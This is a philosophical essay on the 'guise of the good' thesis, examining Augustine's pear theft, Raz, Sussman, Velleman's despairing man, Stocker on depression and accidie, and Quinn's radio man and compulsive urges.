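Augustine of Hippo gives critics of the guise of the good a real example. In the second book of his *Confessions*, written in his forties, he describes a theft from his sixteenth year. Late one night he and some friends went to a pear tree near his family's vineyard. The fruit was not tempting in colour or flavour, and he had plenty of better pears at home. The boys shook the tree, carried off a huge load, tasted a few and threw the rest to the pigs. Augustine says that "all my enjoyment was in the theft itself and in the sin". The New Oxford Review's *Tyranny of the Perverse Will* accepts his account and treats the theft as an example of a will that chooses evil for its own sake.

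Schmid, in *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear Theft*, contrasts the boys with Eve, who eats the forbidden fruit in Genesis because she thinks it is good food and will make her wise. We can understand Eve even if we think she was wrong. The boys had no use for the pears and already knew that stealing was wrong. Schmid also distinguishes the theft from an effect described by St Paul, in which prohibiting something draws attention to it and so makes it attractive. A sign forbidding people to rob the tree might have had that effect on the boys without their thinking about right and wrong, but Augustine claims that they stole the pears *because* they knew that stealing them was wrong.

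This claim troubles Augustine because he thinks that crimes need motives. He says that when we ask why a man committed murder, we expect to hear that he wanted the victim's wife or property, feared losing something, or wanted revenge. Nobody would believe that he killed for the sake of killing. So Augustine tries to work out what attracted him to the theft.

### Company and counterfeit freedom

One of Augustine's explanations for the theft is that he was imitating God's freedom. He could not overthrow God's law, but by breaking it and going unpunished he could feel as if it did not bind him. He compares himself to a prisoner acting out a crippled sort of liberty, and calls the result "a darkened likeness of Thy Omnipotency". On this explanation the theft had to be wrong, because taking pears with permission would not have made him feel free. Anscombe's Satan sees a similar good in evil.

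His other explanation is that he was with friends. He repeatedly insists that he would never have done it alone. He says that even bad friendships have their sweetness, and that boys in a gang become ashamed of not being shameless.

Aquinas thought that explanations like these reconciled the story with the guise of the good. He held that a person can will something evil as a means to an end, or accept it as a side effect, but can never chiefly want it. He therefore took Augustine to have chiefly wanted to behave like his friends, to experience something, or to do something against the rules. The last suggestion needs the most explanation, because a boy whose chief aim is to break a rule seems to want the wrong as such, unless we can say what he sees in breaking it. Augustine explains what he saw in it through his comparison with the prisoner.

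Robert O'Connell objects that the two explanations conflict, because a boy determined to show that he answers to nobody should not care so much what his friends think. Schmid agrees, and finds the usual attempts to combine them unconvincing. Scott MacDonald suggests that neither motive was strong enough without the other. Schmid replies that the more a boy acts from shame before his friends, the less he is asserting his freedom. Colin Starnes suggests that the boys needed one another as witnesses, since only fellow offenders would give each other the illusion of absolute freedom. Schmid thinks this reading makes Augustine comic, because it has him recruiting experts to confirm that he has rebelled correctly.

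This conflict is less of a problem for the guise of the good than Schmid suggests. An agent can see several goods in an act even if those goods do not fit together well. Teenagers often want independence from their parents and the approval of their friends, and they may try to win that approval by showing their independence. If Augustine wanted both freedom and friendship, he saw two goods in the theft.

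Schmid's own proposal depends on the boys having acted together. Each boy could have a reason to join in, such as company or excitement, although none saw any point in stealing those particular pears. Schmid imagines one bored boy climbing a fence, another tripping over a ladder, a third pointing to the tree and a fourth finding baskets, until they end up feeding the pears to pigs. This would explain why they took bad fruit when they might have stolen a pie from a window sill. But it makes the theft aimless, whereas Augustine claimed that it aimed at the bad.

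Schmid therefore adds a second case, the "Subverters", a gang of students whom Augustine knew in Carthage. They humiliated strangers for no reason and were proud of their name. Schmid argues that such a gang can define itself by rejecting what everyone else values, so that its acts have to be wrong in order to express what it is. Each member joins for the sake of belonging, but Schmid thinks that the group as a whole acts under the guise of the bad. Since each member sees a good in taking part, the case doesn't refute the thesis about individual agents. It would count against the thesis only if the thesis also applied to groups, and it is unclear what it would mean for a group to see something as good or bad apart from how its members see it.

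Augustine is not satisfied with his explanations. At one point he says that the company was "nothing" and that his pleasure was in the offence, which the company prompted. He ends by asking who can untangle such a knot. His certainty that he would not have stolen alone is the best evidence that wrongness was not the only attraction. If it had been, stealing alone would have attracted him just as much, because it is just as wrong.

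Gareth Matthews answers that the company merely removed the boys' inhibitions, and that they wanted to flout morality. Schmid objects that this leaves out the shame and the friendship, which Augustine mentions. Schmid also thinks that even if Matthews is right about the company, it gave the boys a special thrill, and a thrill is a good in the sense the thesis requires.

### Despite its badness, for what it brings, or for badness alone

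People can want a bad thing despite its badness, for the sake of a good that its badness brings, or for its badness alone. A hungry boy who steals pears to eat wants them despite the wrong, and would be just as happy if the owner gave them to him. A bored boy who steals for the thrill needs the theft to be wrong, since picking pears from his own tree wouldn't thrill him. A boy who steals to defy God, or to belong to a gang that admires daring, also needs it to be wrong. A boy who stole for badness alone would want the theft to be wrong, but not for the sake of anything else.

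Only the boy who steals for badness alone is a counterexample to the guise of the good, because the others all see some good in what they do. He is hard to tell apart from the boy who steals for the thrill, since both can truthfully say "I did it because it was wrong" and both would lose interest if they learned that the owner had left the pears out for anyone. They differ only in how they would answer Anscombe's further question of what is good about its being wrong.

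Perverse motives may also be mixed. Someone might be attracted to a theft both by its wrongness and, separately, by the prospect of fun. Her motive is partly perverse, but she sees some good in the theft, so she is not a counterexample to the thesis. The critic needs someone who is attracted to an act only by its badness. She can still be a counterexample if the badness also repels her, since a person can be reluctant to do something and still see nothing good in it.

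### Raz's two versions of the guise of the bad

In *The Guise of the Bad*, Raz (2016) assumes that an act's being bad is never a reason to do it, and considers whether anyone could act as if it were. He distinguishes two versions of the guise of the bad. On the normative version, a person can believe that an act is bad and do it for that reason, treating its badness as counting in its favour, as someone else might treat an apple's tastiness as counting in favour of eating it. On the motive version, the features that make an act bad can move a person to do it without her having any relevant false beliefs, such as the belief that those features are good. She need not regard them as her reason, or know that they move her.

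Raz thinks that the motive version is true and that it is compatible with the guise of the good. On his version of the guise of the good, people who act intentionally believe that there is some good in what they do, and they act because of that belief. A motive, by contrast, is whatever brought the act about, and the agent may be wrong about it or unaware of it. Suppose that a reviewer writes a harsh report because the prospect of humiliating the author draws him to the task. He doesn't think that humiliating her is good. But he thinks that his criticisms are correct and worth making, so he sees some good in writing the report even though his motive is cruel.

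But the reviewer may not be writing *because* he thinks the criticisms are worth making. Raz discusses this problem as one of masking beliefs. In his example, someone injures a man by accident, and the man's desire for revenge leads him to believe that the injury was deliberate and that he therefore has a reason to retaliate. According to Raz, the desire for revenge really produces the retaliation, while the belief hides this from the man and allows him to go ahead. The man believes there is some good in retaliating, as the thesis requires, but it is less clear that he retaliates because he believes it. Raz considers narrowing the thesis to exclude such cases, but points out that self-deceived people are still trying to be guided by reasons, and concludes that the choice matters little.

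This matters more than he allows, because if a masking belief is enough to satisfy the thesis, then anyone who makes up an excuse for what he is already set on doing satisfies it. The perceived good would then accompany the act without explaining it, whereas the argument from intelligibility was that we cannot make sense of an action without the good the agent sees in it. A defender would do better to say that the man sees some good in revenge itself, which is plausible because people commonly think of revenge as getting even.

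The normative version is harder to accept. Raz argues that to treat something as a reason is to treat it as making the act worth doing, and that we cannot make sense of someone who treats badness this way. If a woman says she is doing something because it is bad, we have to look for another reason. Perhaps the act is bad for someone she enjoys harming, or people think it bad and she wants to shock them.

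Raz allows one possible exception to the guise of the good, an agent he calls Luciferian, who aims to defy the limits of thought. This agent knows that badness cannot make an act worth doing but tries to make it do so anyway, as someone might try to add one to one without getting two. He may come to believe, irrationally, that he has turned badness into a reason by choosing to, and Raz says the thesis would then have to allow an exception for him. Or this may be a masking belief that lets him think he has succeeded. In that case he acts intentionally, but not for the reason that the act is bad, and the thesis stands.

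The exception may not be needed. Raz himself holds that anyone who takes something to be a reason for an act thinks it makes the act good in some respect. A Luciferian who believed badness was a reason would therefore see some good in his act, however confused he was. Raz also mentions a rebel who wants to act for a reason without taking anything to show that the act is worth doing. This rebel would be a better counterexample if he could do this, but he seems to see something worthwhile in the rebellion itself.

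### Perverse reasons

*Perverse Reasons*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy*, assumes that people can act for the reason that an act is bad, and examines what kind of reason that is. This may seem a natural starting point to someone who doesn't already accept Raz's link between reasons and the good. Raz looks for another motive because he thinks the one the agent gives makes no sense, but without the link it might make sense. The assumption needs an argument too, though, because describing how a perverse reason would work doesn't show that anybody has ever acted on one.

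David Sussman offers such an argument in *For Badness' Sake* (2009), which the blog post *Sussman, David* (2010) summarises. He points out that malice and spite are familiar to us, though they ought to seem as baffling as the desire for a saucer of mud if intentional action always aimed at some good.

Sussman's account of intentional action begins with a well-known problem for Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the companion on his rope and believes that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that he lets go. A suitable desire and belief have caused the fall, but he did not drop his companion intentionally. Sussman thinks the climber's action lacks guidance. Someone who acts intentionally has a concern that makes her alert to opportunities and dangers, and she adjusts what she does accordingly. He thinks a perverse concern can provide this guidance, since even a person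 who sets out to eat excrement can do so in better and worse ways.

Raz agrees that guidance solves the problem of the climber. He notes that defenders of the guise of the good must also connect the reasons that guide an agent with the good, and that Sussman doubts this connection. In the pear theft, a concern to do wrong could have guided the boys. They would have kept a lookout, and they would have lost interest if the tree had turned out to be their own. But a concern for excitement would have guided them in the same way. So Sussman's account explains how a theft done for badness alone could be intentional, but not how we could know that the boys saw no good in it.

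Sussman also thinks that perversity has limits. If someone made badness his general policy, it would become his own conception of the good, or else he would lose sight of what he was trying to do. Sussman argues that people have to justify their aims to others and get help with them, which is difficult for someone who aims at the bad. He concludes that the traditional view is true of action in general but not of every particular act. The Subverters cast some doubt on the argument, since they had no trouble finding help. But they could offer recruits friendship and a name to be proud of, which a person devoted to badness alone could not.

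### The cutting remark

In the draft paper *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin imagines a woman who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt the listener. The woman admits that this is her reason and that it makes the remark thoroughly bad. Kirwin replies that the woman may sincerely judge the remark *morally* bad while seeing some other kind of good in it, such as a benefit to herself. Kirwin understands "good" very broadly, so the woman need only see her reason as supporting the remark in some way.

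The woman might deny even this. She might say that she wanted to hurt him, that hurting him was in no way worth doing, and that nothing counted in favour of the remark. Kirwin thinks that people can act like this while in control of themselves, and that we should sometimes believe them. Kirwin therefore gives up the claim that every intentional action involves seeing some good, and defends the thesis as an account of what intentional action is like when nothing has gone wrong with it.

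Kirwin develops this defence with other examples, but it also applies to the remark. Once the woman says that hurting him was not worth doing, we naturally ask again why she did it, and she can only repeat that she wanted to hurt him. She may even ask herself the same question in exasperation. According to Kirwin, she then relates to her own action somewhat as an onlooker would. She could have stopped, but she does not experience the remark as fully her own doing. Kirwin concludes that such actions are intentional only in a defective way, and that someone who knew only such actions would not understand what intentional action is.

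Kirwin considers the objection that these actions fall short only of some further ideal, such as wholehearted action, and are perfectly good examples of *intentional* action. She answers that they lack the agent's full sense of doing the thing herself, on purpose, and that this sense is central to intentional action. The answer fits a woman who is exasperated with herself, but spiteful people are often composed. The woman may choose her words carefully and feel that the remark expresses exactly who she is. Kirwin would then have to say that the woman sees some good in the remark, or admit that she acts with full agency and sees none. The obvious good is the satisfaction of hurting him, but we need some evidence that she wants it.

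### Observers and the agent's own report

An observer could get some of this evidence by looking at what happens when the circumstances change. If a thief gives up stealing once there is no risk of being caught, he probably stole for the thrill. If the woman would have kept quiet without an audience, she probably wanted to look clever. Such tests can show that someone wanted a bad thing for some good that came from its badness. They are less useful for showing that she saw no good in it, because each test rules out only some of the possible goods. Raz makes this harder to show by allowing that a person's belief in the good of her act may be implicit, and that she may be unable to put it into words.

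The agent's own report is not decisive either. Taliaferro and Knuths (2023), in *How Sinful Is Sin?*, discuss a man who wants to destroy all human life, including his own. He says that he loves death, and when asked why, he only repeats what he hopes to do. They find his account not credible, because if death is annihilation, there is nothing for him to love. They suggest that he may think life worse than extinction, or want revenge on it. Their argument is weak, because wanting there to be no people isn't a desire for nothing, just as wanting silence isn't. Either of their suggestions could be true of this man, but Taliaferro and Knuths give no grounds for believing either one.

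Kirwin warns against dismissing such reports too quickly. A defender of the guise of the good may reply that some part of the agent must see a good in the act, whatever she says, but this wouldn't show that the agent herself sees one, just as having a blue part doesn't make a ship a blue ship.

Sincere reports of motives can also be wrong. People with masking beliefs give themselves better motives than they have. A penitent may do the opposite, remembering the sin but overlooking innocent attractions such as fun and friendship. Augustine was a bishop confessing the sins of his youth when he wrote about the theft, which is a reason to be cautious about his claim that he loved only the wrong.

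The weight of an agent's report also depends on the version of the thesis. Her sincere denial, after careful thought, that there was any good in her act is strong evidence against the judgment version. It is weaker evidence against the appearance version, because the act may have seemed good to her without her noticing or remembering it. We therefore also need to know how she behaved.

A convincing case of wanting something for its badness alone would therefore need both kinds of evidence. The agent would have to deny, at the time and afterwards, that she saw any good in the act, and have no reason to pose as wicked. She would also have to get no enjoyment from it, and want it just as much without the thrill, the audience or anyone to defy. It would then be more reasonable to believe her than to insist on a hidden good. Augustine does not meet this standard, since he enjoyed the theft and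 would not have gone alone. The woman who made the cutting remark could meet it, but only if hurting the man gave her no satisfaction.

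## Despair, listlessness and the loss of motivation

*Desiring the Bad*, Michael Stocker's 1979 paper, persuaded many philosophers to give up the guise of the good. Stocker was also interested in people who, unlike Satan and the boys at the pear tree, have run out of energy. He rejected the view that motivation follows evaluation, so that we can know what attracts a person if we know what she thinks good. He thought that her moods, energy and interests determine which of the goods she sees will move her.

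Barry (2009), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Psychology*, quotes Stocker's summary of what most philosophers believed, that "the good or only the good attracts". The phrase combines the guise of the good, that only the good attracts, with its converse, that the good always attracts. Someone who sees a good and is not moved by it counts only against the converse. To challenge the guise of the good, a critic needs an example of someone who is drawn to something she sees no good in.

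*Weakness of the will and the appearance of the good* (2008), a university course handout, divides Stocker's examples roughly into failures to be moved by a good and attractions to something bad. It puts depression in the first group, and wanting junk food because it is unhealthy and wanting to harm other people in the second. Despair can belong in either group, since some people in despair lie in bed and others break things, and it is easy to treat the first sort of behaviour as evidence about the second.

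### The embittered politician

One of Stocker's main examples is a politician who believes it would be good to help certain people but has no desire to do it. Stocker supposes that the politician is bitter about how he was treated, has stopped caring about these people, and may even dislike them. A politician could also lack the desire because he thinks he has already done enough for them, or plans to do a great deal for them soon. Stocker doesn't rest his argument on these possibilities, because a sensible defender of the claim that the good attracts will let people choose between goods and spread their good deeds over time. Otherwise the claim would require tireless dedication from everybody.

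A defender may reply that the politician is choosing between goods, because doing nothing protects his peace of mind. Stocker thinks this makes him implausibly egoistic, at least if the defender also holds that the better of two goods attracts more, since the politician would then have to rate his own comfort above the good of everyone he could help. The reply is also unnecessary, because a man's dislike of certain people is enough to explain why he does nothing for them. He may simply want them not to get this help from him, or not to get it at all. If the defender insists that he must then see their going without help as good, Stocker answers that this assumes the claim in dispute.

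Stocker writes of the politician's "indifference or hostility" as if the two were interchangeable, but they bear on different claims. An indifferent politician wants nothing for these people, so he is a problem only for the converse claim, that we want whatever we see as good. A hostile politician wants them to go without, and we can ask what good he sees in that. If he blames them for the way he was treated, he probably thinks they deserve it. Stocker is right that a defender of the guise of the good can't assume there is such an answer, but people with a grievance usually have one. The indifferent politician is therefore the more convincing example, but he does not threaten the guise of the good.

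If bitterness can separate evaluation from motivation in one man, this raises the question of whether the two could be separate in everyone. According to the handout, Sarah Stroud argues that philosophers who separate them must accept the possibility of a world with many agents, none of whom ever acts on a judgment about what she has most reason to do. Such a world is hard to make sense of, because we would have little ground for saying that its inhabitants made those judgments. But Stocker doesn't need to accept that possibility. If evaluation fails to motivate some people, it doesn't follow that it could fail to motivate everyone, just as the existence of some forged banknotes doesn't imply that all banknotes could be forged.

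### Tiredness and accidie

Stocker thinks that failures like the politician's are common. *Humean Externalism and the Argument from Depression* (Swartzer, 2015) quotes a passage in which he attributes them to tiredness, bodily weakness, apathy, despair, inability to concentrate, a feeling of futility and accidie. Accidie is the state in which a person still judges things good but is not moved to pursue them. Medieval writers called it *acedia*, and Aquinas counted it as a sin. Stocker insists that a person in such a state need not think there is less good to be had than before. Often, he says, "one sees all the good to be won or saved" but lacks the will or strength to pursue it.

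The word "sees" could mean that she judges these things to be good or that they still seem good to her. The philosopher Brendan de Kenessey's essay *Depression and the Good*, on the Blog of the APA, gives some evidence that a person can judge something to be good without it seeming good to them. During his first depressive episode, he visited the Grand Canyon with his school choir, and he remembers staring blankly at a view that looked as flat as the painted background in an old film. He says that a depressed person can still believe intellectually that it is good that infant mortality is falling, but cannot experience the goodness of good things.

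If Stocker's listless people are like this, they refute the converse thesis on the judgment version, because they judge things to be good and do not want them. They don't refute it on the appearance version, because the things no longer seem good to them. The defender needs evidence, besides the loss of desire, that the appearance has gone, and de Kenessey's memory of the canyon provides it. But losing the appearance cannot be the whole explanation of why people stop acting. De Kenessey mentions Kant's philanthropist, who is too depressed to feel sympathy but tears himself out of his "deadly insensibility" to help others from duty. If such a man is possible, judging an act to be good can sometimes be enough to move a person to whom nothing feels worthwhile. We would still need to know why it is not enough for others.

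Tenenbaum (2007), in *Evaluation without Motivation?*, admits that accidie is harder for him to explain than weakness of will. Nothing in accidie attracts a person as the cigarette attracts the weak-willed smoker, and Tenenbaum finds it "quite implausible" that the listless person has been won over by the good of staying put. His solution uses a relation he calls conditioning. Things appear good to us from various evaluative perspectives, and each of us admits some of these appearances into a general conception of the good and excludes others. A state of affairs conditions a perspective if it affects whether we should admit what appears good from that perspective.

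Suppose a woman is looking forward to a party when she hears that a close friend is dying. She can still tell that the party would be fun. But she thinks her own amusement is worth pursuing only while her friend is well, so she does not count the fun as a reason to go. Tenenbaum holds that a person with accidie treats a range of goods in this way, as depending on some condition that does not hold. *Demonic despair under the guise of the good?* (Fremstedal, 2019) quotes a passage in which he adds that, in extreme cases, the person treats all goods in this way.

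This is a good description of some grief. A widower may know that the garden is beautiful in June, and feel that its beauty was worth something only while his wife was there to see it. The description fits Stocker's other cases less well. An exhausted man does not think the value of answering his letters depends on his being rested. He thinks he ought to answer them today, but doesn't. Tenenbaum could say that the man has excluded this good from his general conception without realising it, but he would need evidence besides the unanswered letters.

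### Smashing the crockery

However we explain accidie, a person who does nothing does not thereby want what she sees as worthless. Velleman tries to describe someone who does want it. He imagines being thrown into despair by a profound disappointment, so that any attempt to improve his own condition or the world's strikes him as a delusion. In this state he stays at home, refuses all invitations, keeps the shades drawn and privately curses the day he was born. He may also smash some crockery, and he does so because it seems utterly worthless. He is not trying to feel better, since that seems as ludicrous to him as anything else. If smashing crockery seemed good, even if only for a person in despair, he would avoid it.

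Velleman has already argued that desire does not aim at the good. He also uses the crockery example to reject the further claim that anyone who acts for a *reason* must take something to show that the act is good in some way. The man in despair smashes plates in the light of his despair, not as someone in pain cries out. His reason consists of this despair and his wholly negative opinion of the act, since doing something worthless makes sense for a man who has finished with worthy endeavours. He therefore acts for a reason that does not present the act to him as good. From this, Velleman concludes that acting for reasons requires a concern for what makes sense, not for the good.

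Anscombe would presumably ask whether the act's worthlessness makes it seem good to the man in some respect, as an act's evil does for her Satan. Velleman answers that the man would then be looking for silver linings, which nobody in real despair does. This makes the example stronger than the pear theft, because a critic of the guise of the good usually has to show that the agent overlooked or denied every good in what he did, whereas this agent would be put off by any good he noticed.

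However, the man sees a reason for what he does, so he satisfies Gregory's "guise of reasons". Raz, who ties reasons to the good, would say that he also satisfies the original thesis. Velleman has to distinguish "it makes sense" from "there is something good about it".

We can say it makes sense that a jealous man reads his wife's letters without seeing anything good in it, but we mean only that his jealousy explains what he did. It does not follow that he could read them *because* doing so fits his jealousy. For Velleman's example to work, the man must smash plates partly because doing so fits his despair, and we can ask why he wants his behaviour to fit his mood. If he says that acting cheerfully would be a pretence, he sees some good in not pretending. If he has no answer, it is natural to think that his mood is causing his behaviour without being his reason for it. Velleman would reply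 that everyone who acts for reasons cares about making sense, whatever else they have stopped caring about. But then his argument depends on his general theory of action, and the example alone does not establish the conclusion.

The man's choice of crockery is also odd. If he only wanted to do something worthless, he could count the forks or carry a chair from one room to another and back. Velleman sometimes says that it makes sense in such a mood to do what is bad, rather than what is worthless, and breaking useful things is bad. But leaving the taps running would be bad too. If the man would find this a poor substitute, something about smashing attracts him besides its being worthless or bad, and a defender of the guise of the good can suggest that he sees some good in this further feature.

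Barry thinks that a critic of the thesis does not need an example as strange as Velleman's. It is enough to find someone who thinks something bad, sees no good in it and wants it anyway, even if she does not want it *because* she thinks it bad. Barry notes that Stocker already allowed for this, since he was looking for acts that attract us either because of their badness or in spite of it, as long as no perceived good explains the attraction. A man who just feels like breaking plates, and sees no good in doing so, would meet this description. He is also more believable than a man who has resolved never to do anything good again.

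His case doesn't support Velleman's conclusion about reasons, though, because he isn't acting because the act is worthless. A defender of the appearance version can also say that breaking the plates seems good to him at that moment, whatever he thinks of it. Barry begins with a similar case from Edgar Allan Poe, whose narrator stands at the edge of a precipice and longs to fall because falling would be so horrible. But delight is a good, and the narrator also speaks of "the fierceness of the delight" of this horror.

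### What the despairing person has lost

Fremstedal argues that Velleman's despairing man could hardly have been disappointed unless he had lost, or failed to get, something he thought good. When the man swears never to do a good thing *again*, he also admits that he used to do good things. Fremstedal thinks that Søren Kierkegaard describes the same condition in *The Sickness unto Death* without giving up the guise of the good. Fremstedal uses "diabolic" for evil done merely because it is evil, and "demonic" for the extreme despair that Kierkegaard describes, which is full of defiance, malice and rage. He argues that Kierkegaard thinks diabolic evil impossible, and that we don't need it to explain even the worst despair.

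Kierkegaard compares the demonic person to an author's slip of the pen that has become conscious and refuses correction, so that it can stand as proof that the author is second-rate. Such a person sees a point in his misery because it is his evidence against God or the world, and he would have to give that evidence up if he let anyone comfort him. This would explain why Velleman's man avoids precisely what would be good for someone in his state, since it would weaken a grievance he wants to keep.

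Velleman's man curses the day he was born, which sounds like a complaint, but he does it in private, and a man with a grievance should care whether anyone acknowledges it. He might still be complaining to God, or to himself. If he really doesn't mind whether his misery proves anything to anyone, the Kierkegaardian explanation doesn't apply to him. His having lost something he valued doesn't provide another explanation, because a person can grieve over a lost good and see nothing good in what he does next. Fremstedal also acknowledges that Kierkegaard's analysis rests on Platonic and Christian assumptions about the nature of the good that are controversial today.

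Aquinas connects despair with the good more simply. *The Roots of Despair* explains that he treats it as a response to a good that still attracts a person but looks impossible to attain. Hope gives people the energy to pursue a good that is hard to get, and despair dampens both desire and activity. On this account, someone in despair need not have changed her mind about what is good, only about whether she can get it. This may explain why she draws the shades, but not why she breaks plates.

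### Wanting to get up

Many people who have been depressed describe themselves in much the way Aquinas suggests. In his essay for the Blog of the APA, de Kenessey says he is baffled by philosophers who assume that severely depressed people want nothing. When he lay paralysed in bed, he desperately wanted to get up but felt he couldn't, as surely as if someone had handcuffed him to the bedposts. Swartzer quotes Caitlin Davies, who said in a television series about the emotions, "It doesn't matter how much you want to, you can't."

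He also describes Russell Goddard, who had always hated the idea of electroshock therapy but underwent it to prepare for his son's wedding. When the day came, he couldn't get out of bed, and he said that it broke his heart. Goddard's case is good evidence that a desire can survive without moving the person to act, because he showed how much he wanted to be there by accepting the treatment and grieving afterwards.

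Stocker describes depressed people as having less desire. If Swartzer is right, some of them have as much desire as ever but cannot act on it. They see the wedding as good and want to go. So they are not counterexamples even to the converse thesis, only to the stronger claim that seeing something as good always moves us to act.

A philosopher who thinks that a desire is just a disposition to act may object that someone who doesn't even try to get out of bed can't want to go to a wedding. Swartzer replies that we would then have to deny that Goddard cared about his son's happiness. The philosopher could say instead that Goddard was still motivated, but too slightly to notice. But then Stocker's listless people may also be slightly motivated, and their cases would not show that anyone can see a good without being moved by it.

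Swartzer uses Goddard's case against a related argument about moral judgment. Alfred Mele imagines a woman, Eve, who falls into a severe depression after losing her husband and children. She still judges that she ought to look after her sick uncle, but has no motivation to do it. Many philosophers conclude from cases like hers that moral judgments do not themselves motivate us, and that a separate desire must supply the motivation. Swartzer points out that by the same test desires do not motivate us either, since Goddard had the desire but lacked the motivation.

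Mele can reply that we desire to do something only if we are not convinced that we would fail, so a jogger who is too tired even to try another lap merely wishes that she could run it. Velleman, who thinks that we can desire only what seems attainable, would presumably say the same of Goddard. Swartzer answers with a character who is sure that time travel is impossible and only wishes he could do it. The character then hears that an inventor may have built a time machine and starts to think there is a small chance. It seems more likely that he had the desire all along than that this slight change in his beliefs produced it. We can call his earlier state a wish, but it differs from his later one in what he thinks possible, not in what he wants.

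Some research suggests that what depressed people lose is the expectation of success. In experiments that Martin Seligman and Steven Maier published in 1967, dogs that had learned they could not escape electric shocks sometimes stopped trying, even when escape later became possible. The dogs presumably still minded the shocks. Psychologists have used this "learned helplessness" as a model of depression, and studies in the 1970s and 1980s found that depressed people tend to attribute bad events to pervasive and lasting causes, especially their own faults. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, whom de Kenessey discusses, suggests that low mood evolved to save effort that would probably be wasted. He noticed that many of his depressed patients were pursuing goals they could not reach.

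This evidence is indirect, since dogs can't report what they want and Nesse offers a hypothesis and observations of his own patients. A person who gives up easily may want the result less than other people do, think it less likely, or find the effort harder. To find out which has changed, a study has to measure each separately. The answer probably varies. Swartzer doubts that depression undermines motivation in the same way every time, and de Kenessey badly wanted to get out of bed but also felt nothing at the Grand Canyon.

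Swartzer also mentions some psychological evidence, which Michael Cholbi has discussed, that depressed people mainly lose the motivation to look after their own interests and keep more of their motivation to do what is morally right. If that is correct, Eve is not a typical case. But it would support Stocker's idea that mood affects which goods attract us, since depression would weaken our attraction to some goods much more than to others.

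## The man who turns on radios, and compulsive urges

Russell Goddard, who could not get out of bed for his son's wedding, had a desire he couldn't act on. Warren Quinn imagined a man with nearly the opposite trouble, who tries to turn on any radio he notices is off. He isn't interested in music or the news, and he has no further purpose, such as breaking a silence or annoying the neighbours. He is simply disposed to turn radios on, and he sees nothing good in their being on.

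Quinn argued against a common pair of views, that a desire is a disposition to act and that our desires give us reasons. If both were true, the man would have a reason to turn on every radio he sees, but he seems to have none. Quinn concluded that a bare disposition neither gives a person a reason to act nor makes what the person does intelligible. Tenenbaum adds that the man's behaviour arguably doesn't count as intentional action.

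If the man wants the radios on, he is a counterexample to the guise of the good, because he sees nothing good in having them on. If he doesn't want them on, he supports the thesis, since Quinn removed the perceived good from the example and the desire disappeared too. According to *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna 2017), Graham Oddie and Daniel Friedrich agree with Quinn that the man lacks this desire because he sees nothing good in what he does.

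### Does he want the radios on?

Quinn's point about reasons does not settle this. McCormack (2022), in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons and the Guise of the Good*, defends an appearance version on which every felt desire is either an awareness or an illusion of value. An illusion of value is still a desire, but it gives a person no reason to act, and she is entitled to ignore it. So the radio man could want to turn on radios without having any reason to.

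According to a widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. The theory has to mention belief because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it would otherwise imply that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter. This suggests a way to test whether the man wants radios to be on. Suppose he knows of a silent radio in a locked cupboard. If he only reaches for dials that are close at hand, his behaviour resembles a stutter. If he looks for the key, buys batteries and asks a neighbour for help, it is much harder to deny that he wants the radio on.

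A defender of the guise of the good could instead adopt a pleasure-based theory, on which to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be the case and displeased when it doesn't. This definition doesn't mention goodness, so she wouldn't be assuming what she has to prove. If the man feels nothing when the radio comes on, he doesn't want it on. If he is pleased, she can suggest that he sees some good in the pleasure. But many philosophers think that pleasure is a normal effect of getting what we want, not what wanting consists in. A man who goes out to buy batteries for a stranger's radio seems to want something, even if he feels nothing when he gets it.

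Many people probably share Quinn's intuition because they picture a man whose hand moves to the dial almost by itself. The intuition weakens as we imagine him putting more planning and effort into it. An imaginary case can't settle the dispute if our verdict depends so heavily on how we fill in the details, so we can look instead at urges that people really have.

### The mother, the addict and the hand-washer

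Gary Watson, who described the furious squash player, also described a mother with a sudden urge to drown her crying child in the bath. In Hawkins's (2008) retelling, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good*, the mother is exhausted, the baby will not stop crying, and for a desperate moment she wants to push it under the water. She never believes that this would be good, and she is upset to find herself thinking of it. Hawkins takes the case to refute the judgment version. On that version, her desire is a belief that drowning the baby would be good, so she holds two contradictory beliefs and is inconsistent rather than merely tempted.

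A defender of the judgment version may reply that the mother believes only that relief from the crying would be good, which is consistent with thinking the drowning monstrous. Hawkins answers that this replaces the desire to drown the baby with a desire for relief. She grants that a mother could want only relief, but says that to the mother in the example, something about drowning the baby seems good.

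This answer is too quick. Someone who wants a beer because it is cold still wants the beer, and its coldness is what attracts him. Similarly, the mother can want to drown the baby because the crying would stop. Her urge comes while the baby is screaming and would presumably vanish if the baby fell asleep, as we would expect if silence is what attracts her. Hawkins could imagine a mother whose urge came while the baby was splashing happily. But thinking of doing something is different from wanting to do it, and many parents have horrifying thoughts of that sort without being at all inclined to act on them.

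In a 1971 paper on freedom of the will, Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who hates his addiction and struggles against it. The addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he takes the drug anyway, he feels that a force other than his own has moved him. Frankfurt used the example to argue that a person's will can be unfree when he acts on a desire he does not want to act on.

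The addict who hates his desire for a drug may still see something good in taking it, so he is a less serious problem for the guise of the good than he may seem. A dieter may wish she didn't want cake and still think cake is delicious. Likewise, the addict may expect the drug to feel wonderful, or at least to end the misery of withdrawal. He would be a counterexample only if he expected neither and saw nothing else good about taking it.

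Compulsive washing and checking look more promising for the critic. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash until their hands bleed, or get up again and again to make sure the stove is off. Many say this is pointless. They don't enjoy it and would be glad to stop. But they often add that they can't bear *not* to do it, and a defender will say that they see some good in relieving the tension.

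### Whether relief is enough

Relief is clearly a good. McCormack describes Ruth, a passenger on a long flight who wants to stretch her aching legs into the aisle. She knows immediately that she has a reason to stretch, namely that it will relieve the ache. Her legs would ache whether or not she wanted to stretch them, so the prospect of relief explains why she wants to.

The tension of a compulsion fits this pattern only in some cases. Some people check the stove because they fear the house will burn down. Their fear is unpleasant in its own right, and checking calms it, as stretching eases Ruth's legs. Others fear nothing in particular and say only that they can't settle until they have checked. Their tension seems to come from the urge to check. If it does, the prospect of relief cannot explain why they have the urge, because without the urge there would be nothing to relieve.

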